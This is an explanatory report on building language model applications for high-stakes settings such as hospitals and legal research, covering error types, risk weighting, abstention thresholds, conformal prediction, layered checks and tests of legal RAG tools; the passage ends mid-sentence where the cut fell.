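# Designing Language Model Applications to Reduce Errors and Unintended Harm in High-Stakes Use

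## What a high-stakes application is made of and how it can go wrong

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to follow the text it has received. Organisations such as hospitals, law firms and benefits offices, and teams that run servers, usually build an application around the model. The application includes the model, its instructions, data sources, checks, tools, an interface and the people who use it. Its use is high-stakes when a wrong or missing output can cause serious or irreversible harm to health, liberty, money, rights or critical systems. Every model sometimes makes errors, so much of the design work concerns what happens after an error.

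Hospitals already run such applications on a large scale. In July 2026, Duke University's health system opened Scout, an assistant that searches patient records, to 8,306 clinician accounts. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 80,465 tasks from 2,635 users over eleven months of staged release.

### One request, stage by stage

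A doctor opens the record of a 78-year-old woman with a heart-rhythm disorder and weakening kidneys, and asks an AI assistant that drafts medication advice whether her medicines and doses are still right. The patient is imaginary, but the assistant's parts and the ways they fail come from real systems and tests.

The application first places standing instructions before the doctor's question. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, built a reviewer of this kind for records from Britain's National Health Service. Their instructions stated the task, described the record's format and specified the output: whether the patient needs an intervention, a probability, the problems found with the evidence for each, and the proposed remedy. Instructions that help one application can hurt another. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and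 colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested models on 100 cases based on real questions from doctors to specialists, and on 1,000 variants of them. Adding a request for complete recommendations raised the scores of general-purpose models but lowered those of specialised clinical products, probably because their makers had already tuned their own instructions.

The next component is document search. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the application searches for relevant passages, and the model answers from the results. Scout searches clinical notes, laboratory results, medications, and pathology and imaging notes, and links each claim to its source. The search can miss the passage that matters. At Duke, a task that searched a patient's entire history had a median cost of $1.51, compared with $0.13 for a 30-day window, and during 2026 the developers replaced the all-time option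 with a two-year one. That is a sensible way to save money, but a two-year search can miss a drug reaction noted three years ago. The NHS reviewer could not search doctors' free-text notes at all, because its records held only coded entries.

A search can also return genuine but irrelevant material. Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues found that OpenEvidence, a medical search product popular with American doctors, had summarised research that did not apply to a question about managing miscarriage. According to the UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026), OpenEvidence also gave a dangerously high dose of a heart medication.

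The model then writes the draft. Its best-known fault is hallucination, which means stating as fact something that is false or that its cited source does not support. In work with medicines, this includes made-up drug interactions and references, both of which *Safety Monitoring of High-Risk Antibiotics Using Artificial Intelligence* lists among the documented problems. In the work on NHS records, an experienced clinician checked the output for 277 patients. The system had flagged every patient who had a problem and correctly cleared 83.1% of those who had none, but it got all the problems and remedies right in only 46.9% of patients. Among 178 failures, mistakes about context outnumbered factual errors six to one. The model expressed confidence where the record was uncertain, applied standard guidelines without adjusting them to the patient, or misunderstood how clinics deliver care. For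 the 78-year-old woman, such a mistake would be a draft that quotes the guideline dose correctly but does not take her kidneys into account.

Automatic checks inspect the draft before anyone acts on it. A check may be a fixed rule, such as a maximum dose, or a second model. *ClinGuard* (2026) describes software that compares each proposed clinical action with the hospital's current policies and records why it approved or blocked the action. Its developers have demonstrated it on stored records but not in live care. A check can miss a wrong draft or raise a false alarm by flagging a correct one. False alarms do harm because they lead people to stop reading the warnings. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites rates of up to 95% for doctors ignoring or overriding alerts from older, rule-based prescribing software.

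Some applications only produce text. Others are agents, which use tools, or functions that let the model change something outside the conversation. Hyperscribe, the subject of *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), turns the audio of a consultation into structured commands for the patient's chart, including a Prescribe command that creates a medication order. A doctor might disbelieve a wrong dose in a text answer, but a wrong dose in an order is entered in the system that the pharmacy works from. An order can also be entered twice or in the wrong chart.

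The clinician reads the result and accepts, edits or rejects it. Most deployments rely on this stage more than any other, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, weakens it. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of the records, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final documentation. In 118 encounters, however, the assistant led to the full removal of a risk present in the clinician's own first notes. Ong and colleagues also found mixed results when six pharmacists in Singapore looked for prescribing errors that the researchers had planted in 40 written cases. With an assistant, the pharmacists' overall accuracy rose from 46% to 61%, but their accuracy on inappropriate doses fell from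 52% to 43%.

Last, the application keeps a log. Each Scout task leaves a record that links one user, one patient, one response and one set of citations. Duke's security reviewers also wanted a log that someone other than the developers could verify, and the developers now send prompts and responses to a separate hospital index. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) examines what records investigators would need if something went wrong with an assistant whose draft notes clinicians can accept, edit or overwrite. If the log holds only the signed note, nobody can tell whether a mistake came from the model or the clinician.

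Even a complete log does not show which answers were wrong. Someone has to notice and report them, and people tire of reporting. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European university hospital where an assistant went from 28 pilot users to 1,028, while the volume of feedback fell below that of the pilot. Logging also doesn't prevent errors by itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes monitoring, which mainly serves to detect problems and alert someone who can act, from measures that reduce risk directly.

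### Errors, severity and risk

An error of commission is saying or doing something wrong, such as recommending a dangerous dose. An error of omission is leaving out something needed, such as the kidney test that should precede the dose. Wu and colleagues measured both kinds of error by having three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rate every plausible action in a case from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or above counts as an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or below counts as an error of commission. The further the rating is from the middle of the scale, the more severe the error, with 1 and 9 marking severe harm.

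Advice from 20 language models and four clinical products had the potential to cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. *IatroBench* (2026), a test with hypotheses fixed in advance, also found more harm from omission than from commission. On its scale, average omission harm for the six models ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while average commission harm was at most 0.61.

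There are reasons to doubt that this pattern always holds. The software that graded the answers for Wu and colleagues often scored an action as missing when the answer had implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might not expect from a quick consultation. The pattern also depends on the task. Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, studied summaries of consultations. Normand and colleagues report that hallucinations in that study were far more likely than omissions to matter clinically. That seems plausible, since an invented fact in a note becomes part of the patient's history.

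Safety engineers assess risk rather than only count errors, because errors of either type differ so much in consequence. *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC Guide 51, 2014), a guide for people who write technical standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The probability includes how often people are exposed to the hazard, how often something then goes wrong, and whether anyone can still avoid or limit the damage, as a doctor can by spotting the wrong dose.

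The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them for each kind of error and add up the results:

risk = (p₁ × s₁) + (p₂ × s₂) + …

where p is the probability of one kind of error leading to harm and s is the severity of that harm. Wu and colleagues weight mild, moderate and severe harms at 1, 8 and 24. Suppose that one assistant makes 100 mild errors in 1,000 answers, and another makes 5 severe ones. The first scores 100 and the second 120, so the assistant with a twentieth of the errors is the riskier. The exact figures deserve little faith, as the researchers picked these weights because they gave a stable ranking of models, not because anyone had measured injuries. If the severe error is a death, 24 is surely too low, and the argument only gets stronger.

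A buyer who looks only at average harm can miss differences in how often high-harm outputs occur. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning and found that average potential harm was low for both models and for physicians. But 8 of 256 records from one model and 5 of 256 from the other reached the high-harm range, against 2 of 256 from the physicians, though these counts are small.

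Residual risk is the risk that remains after all protective measures are in place. It is never zero, so ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. The tolerable level depends on society's values, cost and what is achievable. Perfection is also seldom the right standard of comparison, because giving no advice can cause harm too. Wu and colleagues scored a hypothetical adviser who recommends nothing and found a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, which was worse than any model they evaluated.

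### The order of preference among protective measures

Guide 51 ranks the ways of reducing risk. Designers should first make the product inherently safe by designing it to remove or reduce the hazard. If that isn't enough, they should add guards and protective devices, and rely on information for the user last. Design comes first because its safety properties are likely to remain effective, while guards can fail or be bypassed and users may not follow the information. The European Union's AI Act has much the same order for high-risk systems (European Commission, *Article 9*), and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies it to the most advanced AI models.

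The familiar measures for language models fit into this order roughly as follows.

| Step | Measures in an application | How harm can still occur |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | No prescribing tool; access to one patient's record at a time; a fixed set of permitted outputs | People lose a useful function, or act on a permitted output that is wrong |
| Guards and protective devices | Automatic checks; abstention (declining to answer, or passing the case to a person); compulsory approval before an action | The guard misses an error, or raises so many false alarms that people ignore it |
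| Information for users | Training, warnings, lists of known weaknesses, links to sources | People do not read it, or forget it under pressure |

Scout has something from each row of the table. It works on one patient's record per task, and security testers who tried to extract other patients' data failed. A commercial detector raised alerts when the testers tried to trick the model into misbehaving. Users must take a course of about eleven minutes before they get access.

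Several popular measures are harder to place. A better model, document search and carefully written instructions all change the design, so by the letter of Guide 51 they belong in the first row. But design ranks first because it can remove a hazard, and these measures only make errors less likely. An assistant without a prescribing tool cannot prescribe, whereas one that has the tool and is told not to use it probably will not. Wu and colleagues give a reason to take the remaining risk seriously, because every model performed worse when physicians altered case details that had no bearing on the right answer. In this respect, an instruction to a model is closer to a warning label than to removing the hazard. Human review can fall in either of the lower rows. It is a guard if the software holds an order until a pharmacist approves it, and information if a banner asks the doctor to double-check.

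Removing a hazard also has drawbacks. Scout does not recommend treatment, so the doctor in the example would get the patient's kidney results and medication list, with sources, but no opinion on the dose. This prevents one kind of dangerous advice, but also any help the advice might have given. In the Singapore experiment, pharmacists with the assistant caught 66% of the planted errors that could have done serious harm, about one and a half times their accuracy without it. Guide 51 warns against reducing one risk in a way that creates another intolerable one. For language models, the second risk is usually an omission, which is easy to overlook because nothing visibly goes wrong.

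### The 2022 joint recommendation

Early policy on language models dealt mostly with people who meant harm. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022), OpenAI's review of two years of selling access to its models, mainly covers spam, disinformation and other abuse, though OpenAI also conceded that there was "no silver bullet for responsible deployment".

On 2 June 2022, three providers of language models, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, issued a joint recommendation with separate headings for misuse and accidental harm. Under "Mitigate unintentional harm", they advised providers to evaluate a model's limitations thoroughly, reduce bias in the training text and use human feedback to make unsafe behaviour rarer. They also advised providers to document known weaknesses, and conceded that even thorough prevention sometimes cannot rule out accidental harm. OpenAI's *Best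 practices for deploying language models* (2022) includes statements of support for the recommendation from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

The recommendation was voluntary and provisional. It offered little to a hospital because, on unintentional harm, it dealt with the model and its documentation and left checks, permissions and review to whoever built the application. Within weeks, *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022) took a more engineering-minded approach to models that write software. It proposed choosing protective measures so that residual risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", a principle that weighs the safety gained against the cost.

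### What different kinds of evidence can show

A mathematical proof can establish that every design of a given type has some limit, but not how often a real hospital will run into it. Offline tests compare measures on identical cases, but they count errors rather than injuries. The cases are also often artificial: Normand and colleagues cite reviews that found real patient data in only 5% of studies. Randomised experiments can isolate how a measure affects people's decisions, though usually on written cases. Trials in working clinics can follow actual patients, but severe harm is rare enough that even a large trial may record few instances. Audits and incident records prove that a failure happens in practice, but they seldom include the number of uneventful uses needed to calculate a rate.

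## Mathematical results on unavoidable errors, withheld answers and layered checks

### Why true training text still leads to errors

A language model would produce some false statements even if every sentence in its training text were true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* for base models, which have completed only the first stage of training, learning to predict a very large body of text. The proof shows that writing a valid statement is at least as hard as judging whether a given statement is valid, so whatever makes the judging difficult also causes errors in the writing.

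The comparison needs a test of judgement. Half of its statements are valid ones from the training text. The other half are errors, picked at random from all the plausible errors, of which there are E. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. A probability above 1/E counts as a verdict of "valid", and anything lower as a verdict of "error". The theorem then links the two tasks:

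share of errors in the model's output ≥ 2 × (share of wrong verdicts) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is about half a percent. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it rates as valid and their total probability in the training text.

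A model can fail the test by giving an error a high probability, in which case it will also tend to write that error, or by giving valid statements too low a probability. A calibrated model gives its low-probability statements, those rated at no more than 1/E each, the same total probability as the training text does. Valid statements can account for at most V/E of that total, so errors must make up the rest. The factor of 2 appears because errors and valid statements each make up half of the test. Training keeps δ small because, whenever there is a gap, scaling some probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions of the training text.

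The expected error rate depends on the kind of fact. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that a model can learn, but nobody can work out a birthday from other birthdays. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues proved that a base model's error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen. The full theorem subtracts some corrections besides δ. These come to about one percentage point with a billion training examples but about twelve with a million, so the bound is weak for small collections of facts. By the same logic, a base model should seldom misstate the usual dose of a common drug, but may well misstate an interaction that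 appears in a single case report.

For simplicity, the theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, that the arbitrary facts are unrelated to each other, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that all errors count the same. Real text contains mistakes and states facts in many ways, which should make error rates higher. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, defines a fact as anything that the source of the training documents can contain. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it stated something absent from Wikipedia, even if it correctly reported the results of this morning's blood test.

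These results do not make errors unavoidable for an application that may decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. The theorem still holds because the program imitates ordinary text very poorly, so its δ is large. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, but that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer. Document search helps by supplying facts that the model would otherwise have to recall. It helps less with miscalculations, and the model can still guess if the search finds nothing useful.

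### When an answer is worth the risk

Developers train base models further, partly to remove falsehoods, but the way they score models rewards guessing. If a correct answer earns one point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model with probability q of being right earns q points on average by guessing. Guessing therefore scores better on average than "I don't know" whenever the model has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know".

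This can change which model looks best. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got over three-quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which often abstained and made far fewer errors. The researchers also tested a simple remedy by having four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Errors and accuracy both fell, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the remedy.

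Their proposal is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention 0, and an error cost t/(1 − t), where t is a number between 0 and 1. The average score for answering is then

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. The best policy is therefore to answer only if confidence exceeds t. A threshold of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1, 75% to a penalty of 3 (the 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3), and 90% to a penalty of 9.

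A designer can also set the confidence threshold for answering according to how much harm an error would do. If an error does L times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the threshold is L/(1 + L). Wu and colleagues gave severe harm a weight of 24, which would put the threshold at 96%. This figure is only an illustration, because their weights compare harms with each other and not with the benefit of good advice.

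The rule also ignores the harm that abstaining often causes. If declining loses c points, the threshold for answering falls to (L − c)/(1 + L). With a penalty of 9 for a wrong answer, the threshold is 90% when declining loses no points and 50% when it loses 4. An assistant should abstain far more readily when its doubtful cases reach a pharmacist within minutes than when a nurse consults it at night with nobody else to ask.

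Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer has not been enough to make it follow the rule. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the stated penalty from 0.1 to 100 points. The models still answered almost every question, even when the researchers told them to use their confidence in deciding whether to answer. Scores improved when the researchers made that decision for the model by applying the threshold to its stated confidence. But on the hardest set of questions, all ten models still averaged below zero at high penalties because they were overconfident, so declining every question would have scored better. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, reported an average confidence of 91%, with an average gap of 84 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy.

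Training can make a model's stated confidence more accurate. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) used a reward of 2p − p² for a correct answer and −p² for a wrong one, where p is the model's stated confidence. If the true chance of being right is q, the average reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p equals q. After this training, the model stated low confidence in most of its remaining wrong answers, so a confidence threshold can catch them.

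He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a small model to follow an accuracy target in the user's instructions. Earlier attempts had failed, largely because a standard training step rescaled the rewards and erased most of the difference between large and small penalties. Without that step, raising the target from 10% to 90% raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest from about 68% to 81%. Users could therefore make the answers more accurate by raising the target, but at the 90% target about 19% of answers were still wrong, nearly twice the 10% that target allows.

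Abstaining lowers coverage, the share of cases in which the application gives an answer, and someone still has to handle the rest. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, two models each answered 38.8% of questions correctly, but the model with more abstentions hallucinated on 30% of questions and the other on 59%. Several models declined about half of all questions, and GPT-oss-20B declined 56%.

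### A guarantee from removing doubtful claims

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns rough confidence scores into a guarantee, even when the scores are badly calibrated. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied it to long answers, which often mix true and false claims. Their method keeps the claims that pass a threshold and deletes the others:

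1. Collect questions like those that users will ask, and have the model answer them. These are the calibration cases.
2. Split each answer into separate claims and give every claim a confidence score. One good score comes from generating five more answers to the same question and counting how many contain the claim.
3. Have people mark each claim as right or wrong. For each answer, find the lowest cut-off that would remove all the wrong claims.
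4. Sort these cut-offs from smallest to largest. With n calibration cases and a tolerated error rate of α, use the cut-off at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold for future answers.
5. In each new answer, delete the claims that score below the threshold and join up the rest.

With 99 calibration cases and a 10% error target, the threshold is the 90th smallest cut-off (100 × 0.9 = 90). A new answer has its own unknown cut-off, which brings the total to 100. If the new case comes from the same source as the rest, its cut-off is equally likely to hold any of the 100 positions, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. When it is, the threshold removes every wrong claim in the answer.

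Suppose the threshold comes out at 0.7, and the assistant summarises the record of the 78-year-old woman from the earlier example. The claim that she takes a blood thinner scores 0.95, the claim that her kidney function has declined scores 0.85, and the claim that a doctor reduced her dose in March scores 0.6. The summary keeps only the first two.

The proof does not depend on how the model works. The guarantee still holds when the scores are poor, but the threshold rises, so the application deletes more true claims along with the false ones. Guaranteeing a lower error rate requires more labelled cases, with at least 99 needed for 1% and at least 999 for 0.1%.

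Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three collections, and checked the claims themselves. About a quarter of the model's short biographies contained no false claims, and deleting around half of the claims raised that share to about 80%. For questions that people had typed into Google, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points. For mathematics problems, deleting about a tenth raised it by a similar amount. The shortened biography of the journalist Michael Valpy left out his date of birth and award nominations but kept his career at a Canadian newspaper.

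Deleting a claim can be an error of omission, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Even an empty answer counts as a success because it contains no false claims. If the method deletes "halve the dose if kidney function is poor" and keeps the standard dose, the remaining text may be true but dangerous. A designer who uses the method for medication advice needs a separate rule for what an answer must contain, and should send the case to a person when something essential has been deleted.

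#### Subgroups and changed conditions

The 90% is an average over cases like those in the calibration set. Suppose an assistant handles 900 patients with healthy kidneys and 100 with failing ones. If 95% of the first group and 45% of the second get answers free of false claims, the total is 900 out of 1,000, which meets the 90% target. But 55% of the patients with failing kidneys, who most need a careful dose, get an answer with a false claim. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) cites a 2021 proof that no method can give an exact guarantee for each type of case without assumptions about the data.

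Designers can improve reliability for groups they know about. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) replaced the single threshold with one that depends on features of the case, and reliability within subgroups improved. But splitting the data leaves fewer calibration cases for each group. In 100 runs reported in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026), the success rate within groups was close to the target on average but varied widely between runs. A hospital calibrates once, so its own success rate for a group could be far from the target.

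The guarantee also lapses if new cases stop resembling the old ones, for example when a clinic starts taking older patients. On artificial data, *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) found that the standard method could miss its target when the mix of subgroups changed. Estimating which subgroup each case belonged to improved the result. On a language task, both versions came near the target, but the standard one was less stable.

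Conformal prediction may miss its target even when the model and the kind of question stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small models on multiple-choice and classification tasks, using the method to produce sets of options that should have contained the right one 90% of the time. They changed only the model's numerical precision and its temperature, a setting that controls how evenly it spreads probability over the options. On one benchmark, the sets contained the right option 90.2% of the time when the settings matched those used in calibration. When the settings differed, the average was 63.9% and the worst case was 50.8%.

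The size of the drop varied between models and tasks, and some mismatches made the sets too cautious instead. This seems to me the more worrying failure, because operators change these settings for ordinary reasons, such as saving memory, and nobody would think of that as changing the application. Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating under every setting that might occur and using the strictest threshold. That restores the guarantee for those settings but makes the sets larger and less useful. Otherwise, the organisation has to keep the settings fixed and recalibrate after any change.

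### Several checks in a row

Applications often pass a draft through more than one automatic check, and the benefit depends on whether the checks miss the same errors. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 drafts contain a harmful error, each check catches 80% of such errors, and someone corrects every draft a check flags. After one check, 20 harmful drafts remain, or 2% of the total. If the second check's misses are independent of the first's, it catches 80% of those as well and leaves 4, or 0.4%. But the errors that the first check missed may be unusually hard to spot. If the second check misses 60% of them, 12 harmful drafts remain, or 1.2%, and if it misses all of them, it adds no benefit.

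Each added layer also increases the number of false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 5% of the 900 harmless drafts, the first raises 45 false alarms and the second adds about 43 more, provided their false alarms are unrelated.

| Share of the first check's misses that the second also misses | Harmful drafts left per 1,000 | Extra harmful drafts caught | New false alarms per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
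| 20% (independent checks) | 4 | 16 | about 3 |
| 60% | 12 | 8 | about 5 |
| 100% | 20 | 0 | 43 false alarms, no catches |

As errors become rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of alerts. If only 1% of drafts were harmful, a single check of this quality would catch 8 of the 10 harmful drafts in every 1,000 and raise about 50 false alarms, so roughly six out of seven alerts would be wrong. If reviewers then start to ignore alerts, the real catch rate will fall below 80%.

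Using models from different companies makes checks more independent, but less than one might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. In a collection of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. In another collection, of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed.

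Kim and colleagues' 60% is the share of questions both models got wrong on which they gave the same wrong answer. The 60% in the table is different, because the table depends on how often the second check fails when the first has failed. Two models could rarely fail together and still give the same wrong answer whenever they did. The finding is more relevant to a check that compares two models' answers and flags disagreements. On similar questions, such a check would miss about 60% of the cases in which both models were wrong. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used as a grader overrated less accurate models because it marked mistakes it shared with them as correct.

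Polling more models doesn't necessarily correct their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a vote count doesn't show which one.

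Attempts to choose more varied groups of models have brought modest gains. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Ron and colleagues in which combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as expected if their errors were independent. The choice of models mattered far more than the instructions they received. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) selected groups of models for diversity and compared them with equally capable groups. The diverse groups shared slightly fewer wrong answers, but the uncertainty ranges included zero effect.

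A better second layer probably uses different information. A fixed rule that checks the dose against the patient's latest kidney result would not repeat a language model's misreading of a guideline, although both will fail if the kidney result is wrong. Designers can measure how often both checks miss the same error by planting errors in drafts and running both checks on all of them. They need many planted errors, because if the first check catches 80% of 100, only about 20 are left to show how well the second check catches what the first one misses.

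### Long tasks and voting

An agent that takes many steps has many chances to fail. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the probability that 100 steps all succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, the probability is about 90% for 100 steps but about 37% for 1,000. This calculation assumes that steps fail independently, that a single failure ruins the task and that nobody corrects mistakes along the way. An agent that tests and corrects its own work can do better, except where a mistake is irreversible.

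In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models' success collapsed beyond five or six disks. The researchers used a separate model call for every move. Each call received the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position.

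They then had the model answer each step repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p at 99% and a lead of three votes, the wrong answer wins about once in a million steps. A 100-step task then succeeds 99.99% of the time instead of 37%. Over the puzzle's million moves, a three-vote lead would give only about a 34% chance of a perfect run, but a four-vote lead would give about 99%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need only a few more votes per step. GPT-4.1-mini, the small model that the researchers used, was more than 99% reliable per step and completed the puzzle without an error using a three-vote lead.

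Splitting the task into steps makes voting practical. If each step is 99% accurate, a complete solution of 1,000 moves would be entirely right about once in 23,000 attempts, so a vote between complete solutions would almost never include two correct ones. Voting after each move compares short answers and stops a mistake before the next step builds on it.

The method fails if a wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and a single wrong answer otherwise, requiring a three-vote lead lowers the chance of success to 23%. Repeated errors on the same step are therefore the main danger. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps and found none that it got wrong both times. In the full run, they also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these often came with confused reasoning. Even so,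 one step needed 18 rounds of voting.

The contrast with Colombian law suggests that voting is useful when errors are occasional slips rather than shared misconceptions. In the puzzle, the model had the correct strategy in its instructions, and a fresh attempt usually avoided its slips. The legal models shared misconceptions, so more votes would only confirm the same errors.

The steps must also be separable. Each needs a clear input, an answer that software can compare with other answers, and a result that contains everything the next step requires. Meyerson and colleagues divided the task into steps themselves, and they leave open whether some important problems cannot be divided this way. Parts of a medication review can be separated, such as extracting the latest kidney result or comparing a dose with a limit. Deciding whether a frail patient should stop a drug cannot, because the answer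 depends on the whole record and on what the patient wants. Most failures in the NHS study were mistakes about context, and if the steps leave out the relevant context, every voter will lack it.

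## Tests of legal research tools that answer from documents

Language models are bad at recalling arbitrary facts such as legal citations. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the application finds the relevant judgments and gives the model their text, so the model does not have to recall them. Medical search products use the same method. In early 2024 an executive of Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said that RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero", and its rival LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested both companies' tools in *Hallucination-Free?*, and their examples show how an answer can go wrong at each stage.

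### From a question to a cited answer

Before anyone asks a question, software splits every document into passages, often a few paragraphs long, because a whole judgment covers too many topics to compare with a one-line question. Splitting can separate a statement from the sentence that changes its meaning. LexisNexis's tool, Lexis+ AI, presented a Missouri law against camping on state land as if it were in force, and cited the judgment in which the state's Supreme Court had struck it down. The model may have received only the background part of that judgment, without the outcome. But outsiders cannot see which passages it received, so it may also have received the outcome and failed to use it.

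The software then indexes the passages. A keyword index records where each word occurs. Many applications also turn each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a user asks a question, the application converts it the same way and searches for the passages with the closest numbers.

Legal research tools can retrieve text that resembles a question but has nothing to do with it. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it cited a real case by a different judge. This was probably because the plaintiff was called William Luther and the short text contained the word "judge" nine times. Searching well can also require legal reasoning. One question concerned an airline that wanted a court to dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. The issue was negligence, but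 Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool that searches only the company's guides for practising lawyers, found material about dismissing bankruptcy and patent cases.

Next, the application ranks the results and keeps a few. In law, the right ranking depends on facts that may not appear in the passage, such as which courts the decision binds and whether a later court has overruled it. Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions as current law, although the US Supreme Court had abandoned it in 2022. It cited a real case that no court had overturned, but relied on that case's description of an older decision that was no longer good law.

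The application then places the chosen passages in the model's input, together with the question and an instruction to answer from those passages. The model still retains what it learned in training, so if a passage states a special rule and the training text contained the general rule thousands of times, the model may follow the general one.

Finally, the model writes the answer and attaches citations. It can misread a passage even when the search chose the right one. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research cited a Supreme Court case for the opposite of what the court had decided, and in another answer it attributed a defendant's promise to a court. It also reported that Nebraska's Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which a state court cannot do.

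In one failure, the Westlaw tool stated an outdated rule without a citation. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations after writing the text and left out any case that the database marked as overruled. If so, this safety feature left readers with no source to check for the statements most likely to be wrong.

### The 2024 test of commercial tools

Magesh and colleagues ran the first preregistered test of such products, registering their questions and plan before collecting the answers. Of the 202 questions, 80 covered general legal research, 70 asked about particular places or recent changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers typed the questions into the tools between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. Another grader, who did not know the original grades, regraded 48 answers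 and agreed on 85% of them.

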